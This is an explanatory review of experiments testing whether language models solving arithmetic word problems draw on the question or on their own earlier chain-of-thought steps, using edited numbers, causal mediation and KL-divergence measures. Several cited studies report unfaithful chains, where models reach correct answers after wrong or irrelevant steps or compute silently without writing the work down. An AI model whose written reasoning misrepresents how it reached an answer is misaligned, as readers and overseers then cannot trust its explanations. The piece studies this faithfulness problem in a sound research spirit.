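# Do fine-tuned language models use the question or their recent steps in chain-of-thought arithmetic?

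## The question and how an edited number tests it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word, a part of a word or a few digits. To write a reply it picks one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole reply y to a question x is therefore a product, in which each factor depends on the question and on everything written so far:

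π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A model can answer an arithmetic word problem at once or write some steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called those steps a chain of thought and showed that eight worked examples in the prompt could get large models to write one without further training. In one of their problems, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model wrote 27 when prompted for only the answer, but when prompted with worked examples, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. When they had the model write the chain after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no chain. So the steps help when they come first, but Wei and colleagues left open how the model computes its answer.

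This invented problem illustrates the difficulty. Mia has 12 boxes of 8 pens. She gives away 20 pens and splits the rest equally among 4 friends. How many pens does each friend get? A correct chain of thought is 12×8=96, 96−20=76, 76÷4=19.

Suppose a model has written the first step of a solution and then writes 96−20=76. It may have taken the 96 from that first step. It may have worked from the question instead, multiplying 12 by 8 again internally without using the first step. Or it may have seen the problem in training and be reproducing the solution from memory. All three would produce the same text, because the question and the steps agree in a correct chain. To distinguish these explanations, researchers change one number so that the question and the steps disagree, keep everything else fixed, and measure how the model's prediction of the next step changes.

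### What training rewards

Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning the training data are prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict each response token by token. For worked solutions, *RASFT* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜᵉ | x, y₍<ₜ₎ᵉ),

where yᵉ is a solution written by an expert. At every token the model predicts from the expert's text so far, never from its own earlier mistakes. Experiments on chains borrow this arrangement. The experimenter supplies some text as if the model had written it, a forced prefix, and lets the model continue (the practice also goes by the name teacher forcing).

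Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model on these pairs without first training a separate reward model. The pairs need not come from human judges. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), developers made 125,000 pairs for the open model family Olmo 3 by using a 32-billion-parameter model to generate the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model to generate the rejected ones.

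In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions and a fixed rule checks them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists two standard collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH, among the training data for one RLVR recipe. If the rule checks only the final answer, a chain of thought that the model used gets the same reward as one it ignored when both end with the same answer.

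In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put their models through the three stages in that order and released the intermediate versions, so other researchers can compare the same model before and after each stage.

None of these objectives determines whether the model should take the 76 from the first step or recompute it from the question. In nearly every correct solution the model trains on, the product in the first step matches the numbers in the question, so both methods would work equally well. Which one the model picks up depends on which is easier to learn.

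### Why nearby text may come to dominate

There is a theoretical reason to expect a model to use the nearby step rather than the question. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked why writing steps helps, given that it adds no new information about the world. They hypothesized that training text has local structure, meaning that things that strongly influence each other tend to appear together, while things connected only through a long series of links rarely do. For example, a Wikipedia page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France seldom gives the climate of the capital. A model trained on such text learns the short links well and the long ones badly, so it can more reliably give the climate of France's capital if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

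In symbols, let A be what the model starts from, C what it wants, and B something in between. If B carries everything about A that matters for C, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A),

and each factor on the right is a relation the model has seen often. Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables in a row, where training shows only neighbouring pairs. Under their assumptions the direct estimate for a distant pair is no better than a uniform guess. The estimate through the intermediate variables is a mixture, with some weight λ on the true probability and 1−λ on the uniform guess, so its squared bias is smaller by a factor of (1−λ)². They call the difference the reasoning gap.

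They then looked for the gap in practice. They trained small transformers (ten layers, the GPT-2 design) from scratch on strings such as "X42=1", sampled from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each string showed only a neighbourhood of the network, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models then had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. Letting the model first generate intermediate variables of its own choosing cut the error sharply when the neighbourhoods matched the real network. It gave no substantial benefit when each string instead showed almost all the variables, and forcing irrelevant intermediate variables on the model did not help either. When the model trained on the correct neighbourhoods and chose its own intermediate variables, they fully screened off the starting variable from the one being estimated 70% of the time, compared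 with 34% when the neighbourhoods came from the wrong network.

Screening off is the part that matters for arithmetic. In the pen problem, 96 screens off 12 and 8 because the later steps don't need them once the number of pens is known. The numbers a question supplies are its premises. After the first step, 12 and 8 are used premises, because that step has already used them to compute a result, while 20 and 4 are still unused.

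It is unclear how far this result carries over to fine-tuned models doing real arithmetic. Prystawski and colleagues used models that did no arithmetic and were not fine-tuned, and they limit their claim to simple worlds of separate facts. Their experiments also show only that intermediate results help, not that they displace the starting point. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) studied a closer case in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, to solve equations such as −4(2x+13)+10=−122. Some versions learned to write out the current equation after every operation, while others learned to write only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides").

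The versions that wrote the equation every time reached 97.3% accuracy, against 58.7% for the versions that never did and 56.4% for a model trained to answer with no steps. They also relied on the equations they had written. A mistake in one equation tended to pass into the next, and when the researchers swapped in an equation from a different problem, the model mostly went on to simplify that one. A written equation of this kind is a complete state, meaning that it contains everything needed to finish the problem. "12×8=96" is only a partial state because it omits the 20 and the 4. A model that attended only to "12×8=96" could not write the second step correctly except by luck or from memory.

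Nadgir and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, a larger model that they did not fine-tune for the purpose. When they masked everything except the prompt and the model's 70 most recent tokens, it kept three quarters of its normal accuracy on GSM8K, although its correct chains ran to nearly a thousand tokens or more. When it could attend to 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead of the recent ones, accuracy fell to zero. The prompt stayed visible throughout, so the experiment tested how much the model relied on distant parts of its chain, but did not measure how much it still used the question.

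### Three edits to the pen problem

In this example, the forced prefix is "12×8=96" and the model writes the second step. The table gives the result that each of four pure strategies would produce for that step. Step-following computes the result from the written steps, and question-following computes it from the question, even where the steps and the question conflict. Copying outputs a nearby number because of its position or wording, without computing anything from it; the version in the table repeats the last number in the prefix. Recall reproduces the solution to a memorised problem.

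| Edit | Step-following | Question-following | Copying | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 | 96 | 76 |
| (a) 12 boxes become 13 in the question | 76 | 84 | 96 | 76 |
| (b) 20 pens given away become 28 in the question | 68 | 68 | 96 | 76 |
| (c) 96 becomes 100 in the written step | 80 | 76 | 100 | 76 |

In edit (a), the question now gives 13×8=104 pens, so a question-following model writes 104−20=84, while a step-following model still writes 96−20=76. In edit (b), the question and the step don't conflict, so any model that uses the question writes 96−28=68, and only a model reproducing a memorized solution still subtracts 20. In edit (c), a step-following model carries the planted error forward and writes 100−20=80, while a question-following model returns to 76.

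No single edit distinguishes all four strategies. Edit (a) does not distinguish step-following from recall, (b) does not distinguish step-following from question-following, and (c) does not distinguish question-following from recall. Any two edits together distinguish all four, at least for a model that uses only one strategy, but real models spread their probability over several.

An answer of 76 under edit (a) is consistent with good reasoning, because 12 was a used premise. The first step already included it, and a careful person who trusted that step would also have gone on from 96. To write 84, the model would have to check the first step against the edited question, detect the mismatch, and redo the step. Prystawski and colleagues' account predicts that a model that reasons well will be insensitive to a used premise, so this insensitivity is no sign of a shortcut. To find out whether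 the model still uses the question, the experimenter has to edit a premise that no step has used yet, as in (b).

The 4 is also unused, but the second step doesn't need it. Changing 4 friends to 2 should therefore leave "96−20=76" unchanged, which makes this edit a useful control. The edit will probably still have some effect. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one token, so that token must cause any later difference. Merin prompted Ouro-1.4B, a small model, with a few solved problems. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations could identify a digit from an irrelevant added sentence 78 to 97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and an irrelevant colour word almost always. A number can affect the model's internal state without contributing to the answer, so the effect of editing a relevant premise needs to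 be compared with the effect of editing an irrelevant one.

Edit (c) has two flaws of its own. First, the left-hand side of the step still reads "12×8", so a model that returns to 76 might have recomputed 96 from that expression rather than using the question. Replacing the step with "Mia has 100 pens" would remove the expression. Second, in models that give each digit its own token, changing 96 to 100 adds a token and shifts everything after it. Changing 96 to 92 avoids this, and the later steps still give whole numbers (72, then 18).

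### Where the forced prefix ends

The same edit can test different abilities depending on where the supplied prefix ends. In edit (b), the question contains 28. If the prefix ends at "12×8=96", the model has to choose the operation, find the number to subtract and work out the result. If it ends at "96−", the operation is already chosen, and the next token shows almost only whether the model retrieves 28 from the question. If it ends at "96−20=", the experimenter has already supplied the old operand, so a reply of 76 is correct subtraction and doesn't show whether the model would have used the 28. Even over thousands of problems, an experiment with prefixes of this last kind could lead researchers to conclude that models hardly respond to the question, when the prefixes had left no need to consult it.

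Under edit (a), the longer prefix "12×8=96, 96−20=" does not cause this problem, because the 20 has not changed. It also improves the test, because an answer of 84 would now contradict the subtraction just before it.

Measuring only the first token has a drawback too. Under edit (c), the first thing a model writes after "12×8=100" may well be another 100, which both step-following and copying predict. They differ only at the result, where step-following gives 80 and copying gives 100, so this measurement would count a copying model as a step-following one.

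### Measuring the shift

The simplest measure is the share of problems in which the edit changes the model's most probable token. It is easy to interpret, but it misses any shift in probability that leaves the top token the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against relying on such all-or-nothing measures in exploratory work. Their guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, covers a related technique that replaces a model's internal activations instead of its text. When many influences add up, a threshold can hide a substantial one, or attribute the whole effect to whichever one happened to push the total past the threshold.

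A finer measure is the change in log probability of a particular token, such as the drop in ln P(76) after the edit. The difference between two candidates' log probabilities, ln P(76) − ln P(84), is better still because it cancels anything that raises or lowers both. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this difference most when measures disagree, but they warn that it can also shrink because the edit has damaged the model's predictions in general.

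KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the edit, P, with the whole distribution after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln [P(token) / Q(token)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and a value of zero means the predictions did not change. Swapping P and Q gives a different number, so researchers have to state the order. The same formula also works when a researcher hides part of the chain instead of editing it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, blocks a model's attention to one span of its chain and takes the KL divergence from the clean predictions to the disturbed ones.

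The table uses invented probabilities to show how the measures differ for two possible model responses to edit (a). The prefix ends at "96−20=", each number is one token, and all continuations other than 76 and 84 are grouped together.

| | Before the edit | Reaction 1 | Reaction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(76) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(84) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| P(anything else) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
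| Top prediction | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| ln P(76) − ln P(84) | 2.89 | 0.54 | 2.48 |
| KL from before, in nats | – | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The top prediction never changes, so the simplest measure shows no effect. KL divergence detects the shift but gives both reactions the same score. In the first, probability moved to the edited question's answer, while in the second the model only became less sure. Only the difference between the two candidates distinguishes partial question-following from confusion. Dalton makes a related point about the score from blocked attention, where a large value shows that the predictions moved but not necessarily that the answer became less accurate.

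If the model was confident in its top token, a change in that token guarantees a minimum KL divergence. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) proves this bound for removing a document from a model's context, and it holds equally for editing a number. If the model gave its top token a probability of at least 1−ε, with ε below one half, and the top token then changes, the KL divergence must be at least 2(½−ε)². For a model that gave its top token a probability of 90%, the minimum is 0.32 nats. A large KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the top token changes, and the table shows cases where the distribution moves a good deal while the top token stays the same.

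### Faithfulness is not correctness

It matters where the 76 came from because people read chains as explanations. A chain is faithful if its written steps are the ones that cause the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide this idea into four conditions in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Altering a step should alter the conclusion (causal relevance). The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor (causal dependence). The chain should disclose every critical cause, though not every internal operation (completeness). The steps should follow proper standards of reasoning (soundness).

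Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether faithfulness requires soundness, one of their four conditions. They say it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but later describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. Other definitions also disagree on this point. *FaithCoT-Bench*, a 2025 test set for judging individual chains, counts flawed but genuine reasoning as faithful and correct steps with no causal effect as unfaithful. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful process to be both procedurally correct and causally tied to the answer.

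Experiments with edited numbers need the looser definition of faithfulness, which doesn't require correct steps. In edit (c), the experimenter plants the error. A model that continues with 100−20=80 and 80÷4=20 gets Mia's problem wrong, but its steps still produced the 20. If faithfulness required correct steps, the planted 100 would make every such chain unfaithful by definition.

The reverse case, a correct answer after incorrect steps, is more worrying for a reader. Barez and colleagues describe models that miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, later use the right value of 13 without comment, and finish with the correct perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different perimeter. Nadgir and colleagues found similar cases in their equation experiments, even before they disturbed anything. In those undisturbed runs, 16.6% of the correct answers from models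 that never wrote out the current equation came with incorrect steps, while models that wrote it every time produced no such cases.

Checking that the steps are correct does not show whether the model used them, either. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which a prompted 137-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two. This is good evidence that the steps were correct but no evidence that they caused the answer, because a model that already had its answer and then wrote a valid justification would pass the same check. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tried to measure correctness and cause separately. They used KL divergence to estimate how much each step depends on earlier ones, and split that dependence into parts that the logic of the chain does and does not explain. In the pen problem, 76÷4=19 needs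 only the 76 from the chain, so any further influence from "12×8=96" would count as unexplained. Across mathematical and other multi-step tasks, the unexplained share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

A chain can draw on the question and still be faithful. In edit (b) the model takes 28 from the question and writes it down, so the reader can see what happened. The problem arises when the model uses a number it doesn't write down, as in "96−20=84". A model that follows the edited step at the second step may also stop doing so later. It could accept the planted 100, write 80, and still finish with 19. Experimenters have therefore also measured how edits affect the final answer. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises the method. Small models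 can take a shortcut at this last stage too, often copying the last number in the chain as their answer.

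## Changing a number in the question

The simplest experiment is to change a number in the question and have the model solve the new problem from the beginning, with no forced prefix. A model that uses the question should give the new problem's answer.

### New numbers for the same problem

Random substitutions can make a problem nonsensical, for example by leaving each friend in the pen problem with a fraction of a pen. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of numbers. In one of their GSM8K problems, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. A language model first turns the problem into an expression, april + april/divisor, with april = 48 and divisor = 2. The procedure discards the problem unless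 this expression gives the published answer, 72.

The language model then writes constraints for each quantity. The April figure must stay a whole number, and the divisor must still relate the two months. The model proposes new values that meet these constraints, here 30 and 5, and the same expression gives the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36. It then lists the exact phrases to replace ("half as many" becomes "a fifth as many"), and ordinary code makes the replacements. The list is needed because a question can mention the same quantity twice, and one leftover mention would make the new answer wrong.

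Barker and colleagues tested three open models without fine-tuning them for the task. They built the edited set only from problems that GPT-OSS, the strongest of the three, had solved in their original form. After strict checks, they kept 732 of the 1,885 such problems from GSM8K and more than 93% of those from MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more regular.

| Model | GSM8K, original (2,000 problems) | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
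|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Barker and colleagues report GSM8K drops of 12 percentage points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4, all measured from a baseline of 100%. That baseline is right only for GPT-OSS, because the other two models had not solved all the original problems. From the totals, Gemma4 must have solved between 80% and 86% of the 1,885 source problems, and DeepSeek-R1 between 82% and 88%. If the 732 retained problems are typical of the source problems, changing the numbers lowered Gemma4's accuracy by about 6 to 12 points and DeepSeek-R1's by about 1 to 7. Simpler problems were probably more likely to pass the checks, so the real drops could be somewhat larger.

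The figure for GPT-OSS has a different flaw. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten will usually pass the selection, but it will sometimes fail on a second attempt even if the numbers haven't changed. Running the model again on the unedited questions would show how much of the 12 points is due to such failures.

### What a wrong answer can mean

Barker and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers by type, and they warn that some may be outputs that ended early or that their scoring program could not read. They cite a 2025 study by Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga for types of error. In that study, models given new numbers often made arithmetic mistakes or wrote invalid steps.

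A model may fail after a number changes because the new arithmetic is harder. *GSM-Plus* (2024), a set of altered GSM8K problems, therefore separates changes that keep the number of digits, such as 16 to 20, from changes that add digits, such as 16 to 1600. A model that fails only on the second kind may set up the problem correctly but get the long multiplication wrong. Barker and colleagues avoided large numbers, but calculations with small numbers can also differ in difficulty. For example, a fifth of 30 is arguably less familiar than half of 48.

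The model may also have memorised the original problem. A model that answers 72 to the new Natalia problem has probably recalled the old solution, whereas 35 looks more like a calculation error. Counting how often the wrong answer equals the old answer would be a simple check for memorisation. It would not be conclusive, because a model that somehow missed both changes would also answer 72, though one that only misread "a fifth" as "half" would answer 45.

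An earlier test found little sign of memorisation. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, introduced Minerva, a general language model trained further on mathematical and scientific text. They took twenty MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved by majority vote over many attempts, edited either the wording or the numbers by hand, and compared the share of correct attempts before and after. The two shares were correlated, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. Using many attempts per problem makes this comparison much less vulnerable to luck than using a single answer, but with only twenty problems, a drop of a few percentage points would be easy to miss.

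A correct answer to the new question doesn't show that the written steps are sound. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the same model's solutions to 100 unedited MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. For problems at the hardest level, the estimate was 30%.

### Edits that should not change the answer

If a model changes its answer after an edit to the numbers in a question, it may be using the new numbers or its answers may just be unstable. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two by adding edits that keep the correct answer the same. In one of their problems, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, for a total of 25. Changing the numbers to 12 and 14 should change the model's answer to 26, while changing them to 10 and 15 should leave it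 at 25.

Let N be the numbers in the question, G the correct result and R the model's result. In a good solver N affects R only by way of G. Stolfo and colleagues define

total effect = E[δ(P, P′)], with new numbers drawn freely,

direct effect = E[δ(P, P′)], with new numbers drawn so that G stays the same,

where P and P′ are the model's predictions before and after the edit. In the simpler version, δ is 1 if the most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. An ideal solver would have a direct effect of zero and a total effect close to one.

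They applied this to thirteen models that had to give the result without writing any steps. Nine had only general pretraining, from small versions of GPT-2 up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and four were instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX, the top answer changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. But on a second measure, based on the probability of the correct result, the total effect was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX. So these models shifted probability towards the new result, but rarely by enough to make it their top answer.

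The instruction-tuned GPT-3 Davinci-003 did far better on problems with two numbers, where the two effects differed by 84%. With three numbers, its direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87, meaning that it changed its answer 87% of the time after edits that should have made no difference. This rise probably just reflects the model's failure to solve the problems, because a model that mostly guesses will guess differently when the numbers differ. It shows that the model could do little with three numbers when it wrote no steps.

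### Responsiveness during training

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed a similar measure through training. They define counterfactual responsiveness as the share of originally correct answers that change as they should after an edit:

CFR = Pr(correct on the edited problem | correct on the original).

Jin and colleagues used ProsQA, a graph search task with no arithmetic. Each problem describes a network of one-way links in sentences, and the model must choose which of two candidates can be reached from the starting point. The researchers changed a link so that the other candidate became correct, and verified the new answer with a search program. This worked for 405 of 500 test problems.

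They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in four ways. One version wrote out its reasoning, and another gave only the answer. A third used COCONUT, which starts with written steps and replaces them one by one with internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself. The fourth used CODI, which works with six such vectors from the start and learns from a copy of the task with written steps.

At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, responsiveness was 0.725 for the version that wrote its reasoning, 0.166 for COCONUT, 0.038 for CODI and 0.003 for the version that gave only answers. Picking a candidate at random would score 0.5. The three versions that scored below this usually repeated their original answer, presumably because they relied on a cue that the edit left unchanged.

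Between epochs 11 and 20, COCONUT's accuracy on unedited problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Responsiveness fell when training replaced the third written step, and when Jin and colleagues delayed that change by six epochs, the fall came six epochs later. They also saw accuracy rise while responsiveness fell in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a larger model that they trained on the task.

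A control ruled out the possibility that any edit would sharply lower accuracy. On 345 problems late in training, accuracy was 96.8% after edits that preserved the answer and 20.9% after edits that changed it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the edited networks may still have been unlike the training data.

The version that wrote out its steps was less accurate on the original problems than COCONUT, which did not write them out, but much better at following a change in the question. Written steps seem to help a model use the question here, which does not fit well with a simple trade-off between using the question and using recent steps. Whether the same holds for arithmetic is unknown. Jin and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, but there they replaced internal states and did not measure how well the models followed changes to the question.

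### Steps that cite a premise but don't react to it

All the measures so far score only the final answer. In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) checked every step of the reasoning on 50 logic problems from the ProntoQA collection. Each problem links invented categories ("bonkuses are bunkuses") and comes with a proof showing which premises each step needs. Nakamura replaced one category word with a new invented word, reran GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned, and compared each step's conclusion with the original.

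In all 150 cases where a premise supplied the category in a step's conclusion, changing the premise changed the conclusion. But in 30 cases, a step cited a premise and did not change when Nakamura changed that premise. GPT-4o had solved all 50 problems, yet in 33 of them at least one step did not change in response to a changed premise that the proof required.

These numbers mostly reflect how the edit works, so they are weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In one problem, GPT-4o wrote that Stella is a bunkus because bonkuses are bunkuses and Stella is a bonkus. The main version of the test replaces "bonkus" everywhere in the question, so the premises become "zqbonkuses are bunkuses" and "Stella is a zqbonkus". It still follows that Stella is a bunkus, so a perfect reasoner would write the same conclusion. Nakamura calls this a documented blind spot for premises that introduce an individual,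 and all 33 problems involve only such premises. A second version of the test changes the word in just one premise, which breaks the argument, and in Stella's case it detects that the conclusion depends on the premise.

Changing a number in the question can show whether a model uses it only if correct reasoning would then give a different result. If 12 boxes of 8 pens become 8 boxes of 12, the total is still 96, so getting 96 again doesn't show that the model ignored the numbers.

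In the audit, Nakamura also counted 39 false alarms, where a step changed although it did not depend on the edited premise. Nakamura attributed 36 of them to GPT-4o varying its output between runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

### Reacting to a number in the wrong direction

The opposite failure is a model that reacts to every number but combines them incorrectly. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short calculations such as

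m = 16−5, z = 11−m, b = z+22, b = ?

The model had to give b without writing any steps. Worked through in order, m is 11, z is 0 and b is 22. (All results are modulo 23, which keeps every number to a single token.)

The model reached 100% accuracy on problems of up to five steps, the longest in its training data, when the premises were always in the order of calculation. It also reached 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Lin and colleagues then trained a model on shuffled premises. On five-step problems, its accuracy was 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 4% when two did. These figures are for test premises in calculation order, and other orders gave similar results.

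Lin and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortcut in which the model adds and subtracts the numbers using the signs they appear with. If the second equation were z = m−11, the shortcut would correctly give 16−5−11+22 = 22. With z = 11−m, it wrongly gives 16−5+11+22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23.

Changing a number in the question would expose this shortcut only in some problems. If the 16 becomes 17 in the version with z = m−11, the correct answer and the shortcut's answer both go up by one. In the version with z = 11−m, the correct answer goes down by one, but the shortcut's answer still goes up. To detect the shortcut, a test must therefore check whether the answer changes correctly on problems where the shortcut would change it incorrectly.

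Larger models had the same difficulty when Lin and colleagues gave them three-step problems and told them to answer directly. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open instruction-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to roughly 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so length alone can't explain the fall. Lin and colleagues infer that the larger models use shortcuts too, but their only evidence for these models is the pattern of errors. These results don't show how the same models behave when they write out their steps, which would give them m and z as plain numbers.

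### Choosing the next premise

A model that writes its steps still has to go back to the question for premises it has not used yet. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) studies how models choose the next premise. In one example, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. To find Judy's total, a model needs Peggy's number and then Walter's. The premise about Judy's mother is a distractor, but it contains the name of the person the question asks about.

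Aoki and colleagues gave worked examples to PaLM 2, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for the shortest solution. When they added a distractor to GSM8K problems, PaLM 2 used it in 57.9% of cases if it had a matching name and 18.4% if it was random. GPT-4 used it in 35.5% and 21.1% of cases, respectively.

In the main experiment, Aoki and colleagues used artificial five-step problems and supplied the correct earlier steps as a forced prefix. Each step had a distractor that mentioned the same person as the step before. They measured how often a model chose the distractor over the correct premise. Models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, typically more than half the time, and the trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They suggest that the models can plan only a few steps ahead and rely on surface cues when the answer is further away.

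A model can fail to react to an edited number simply because it picked a different premise. Because the prefix is forced, earlier mistakes can't explain that choice. But the experiment tests which premise a model selects, and a model that selects correctly might still get the other value it needs from either the question or the chain.

### Holding the chain fixed

When a model solves an edited problem from scratch, its steps change to match the new question, so even a perfect score can't show whether the model is following the question or its own earlier steps.

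Edit (a) to the pen problem avoids this by changing the question and keeping the old chain. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) describes this design using causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the chain, and the part that does not. The possible comparisons are listed below, where X₀ and R₀ are the original question and its chain, and X₁ and R₁ are the edited question and its chain.

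| Comparison | Before | After | What can move the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solution | X₀, R₀ | X₁, R₁ | Question and chain together |
| Direct effect | X₀, R₀ | X₁, R₀ | The question alone |
| Indirect effect | X₀, R₀ | X₀, R₁ | The chain alone |

A large direct effect means that the model relies more on the question than on the steps. The paper's example replaces "Vulcan" with "Neptune" and does not involve numbers, and none of the edited-number studies above uses this design.

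*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a similar test on text questions, where the evidence is a set of paragraphs. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, removing all the evidence but keeping the finished chain changed 24.0% of answers on the HotpotQA dataset, while removing the chain but keeping the evidence changed 44.8%. Removing the chain had the larger effect in eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset. However, this test covers the point where the model gives its final answer, when the chain already contains a conclusion to repeat. A model halfway through a calculation has no such conclusion and may need the question more.

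A model can also get the answer from the question without using its written steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an example from artificial grade-school problems. One problem says that a bass has 11 of a certain bone and that a shark has as many as the bass. A model wrote steps about canned peas and chicken wings, all equal to zero, and then gave the correct answer, 11. It could have copied that number from the question. But after writing steps about canned peas, the same model also solved a problem that needed addition, so it must have done the sum without writing it down.

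## Changing a number in an earlier reasoning step

Edit (c) to the pen problem keeps the question the same but changes a result the model has already written, so that 12×8 = 100. If the model carries the 100 through to its answer, the chain influenced the answer. If the answer is still 19, the edited number did not determine it, and the experimenter has to find out what did.

### The first experiments

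In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought written by a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant. A second model, without that fine-tuning, rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake. The researchers deleted everything after that sentence, had the first model write the rest, and asked for a final answer. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The mistaken sentence had 20% instead of 24%, and the first model then calculated 20% of 30%, which is 6%. Since 6% was not one of the multiple-choice options, it chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

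The researchers put the mistake at different steps in the chain and recorded how often the final answer stayed the same. Their score for each task is roughly the average share of answers that changed. It was 0.52 for AQuA (algebra word problems) and 0.07 for ARC Easy (grade-school science questions). Some AQuA answers would probably have changed even without the mistake, because the model sampled the rest of each chain with some randomness and was right only 43% of the time with an intact chain.

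Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on its chain on tasks it could not do without one. On ARC Easy it scored 96% with or without a chain, while on AQuA the chain raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. They tested this idea on models of different sizes with a simpler measure, the share of answers that stay the same without a chain. On seven of eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter one. On artificial addition problems, the share of unchanged answers rose with model size and was higher for easier sums.

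This is the source of the common claim that larger models have less faithful chains, but the comparison across model sizes came from removing the chain, not from adding mistakes to it. A model that doesn't need a chain may still follow one that contains mistakes.

### One wrong number in a word problem

Another 2023 experiment made a smaller and more exact edit. The experimenter took GPT-4's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed one randomly chosen number in each by up to 3, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was still correct in 68% of cases, compared with 63% for GPT-4 before instruction tuning and 33% for GPT-3.5. Each model was given only 100 problems, and GPT-3.5 had solved just 43 of them, so its figure could be off by about 14 points.

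On the problems it could solve only with a chain, GPT-4 still reached the correct answer after 65% of the edits, so it had not simply worked out the answers in advance. It could have done this by redoing the one damaged calculation, without solving the whole problem internally.

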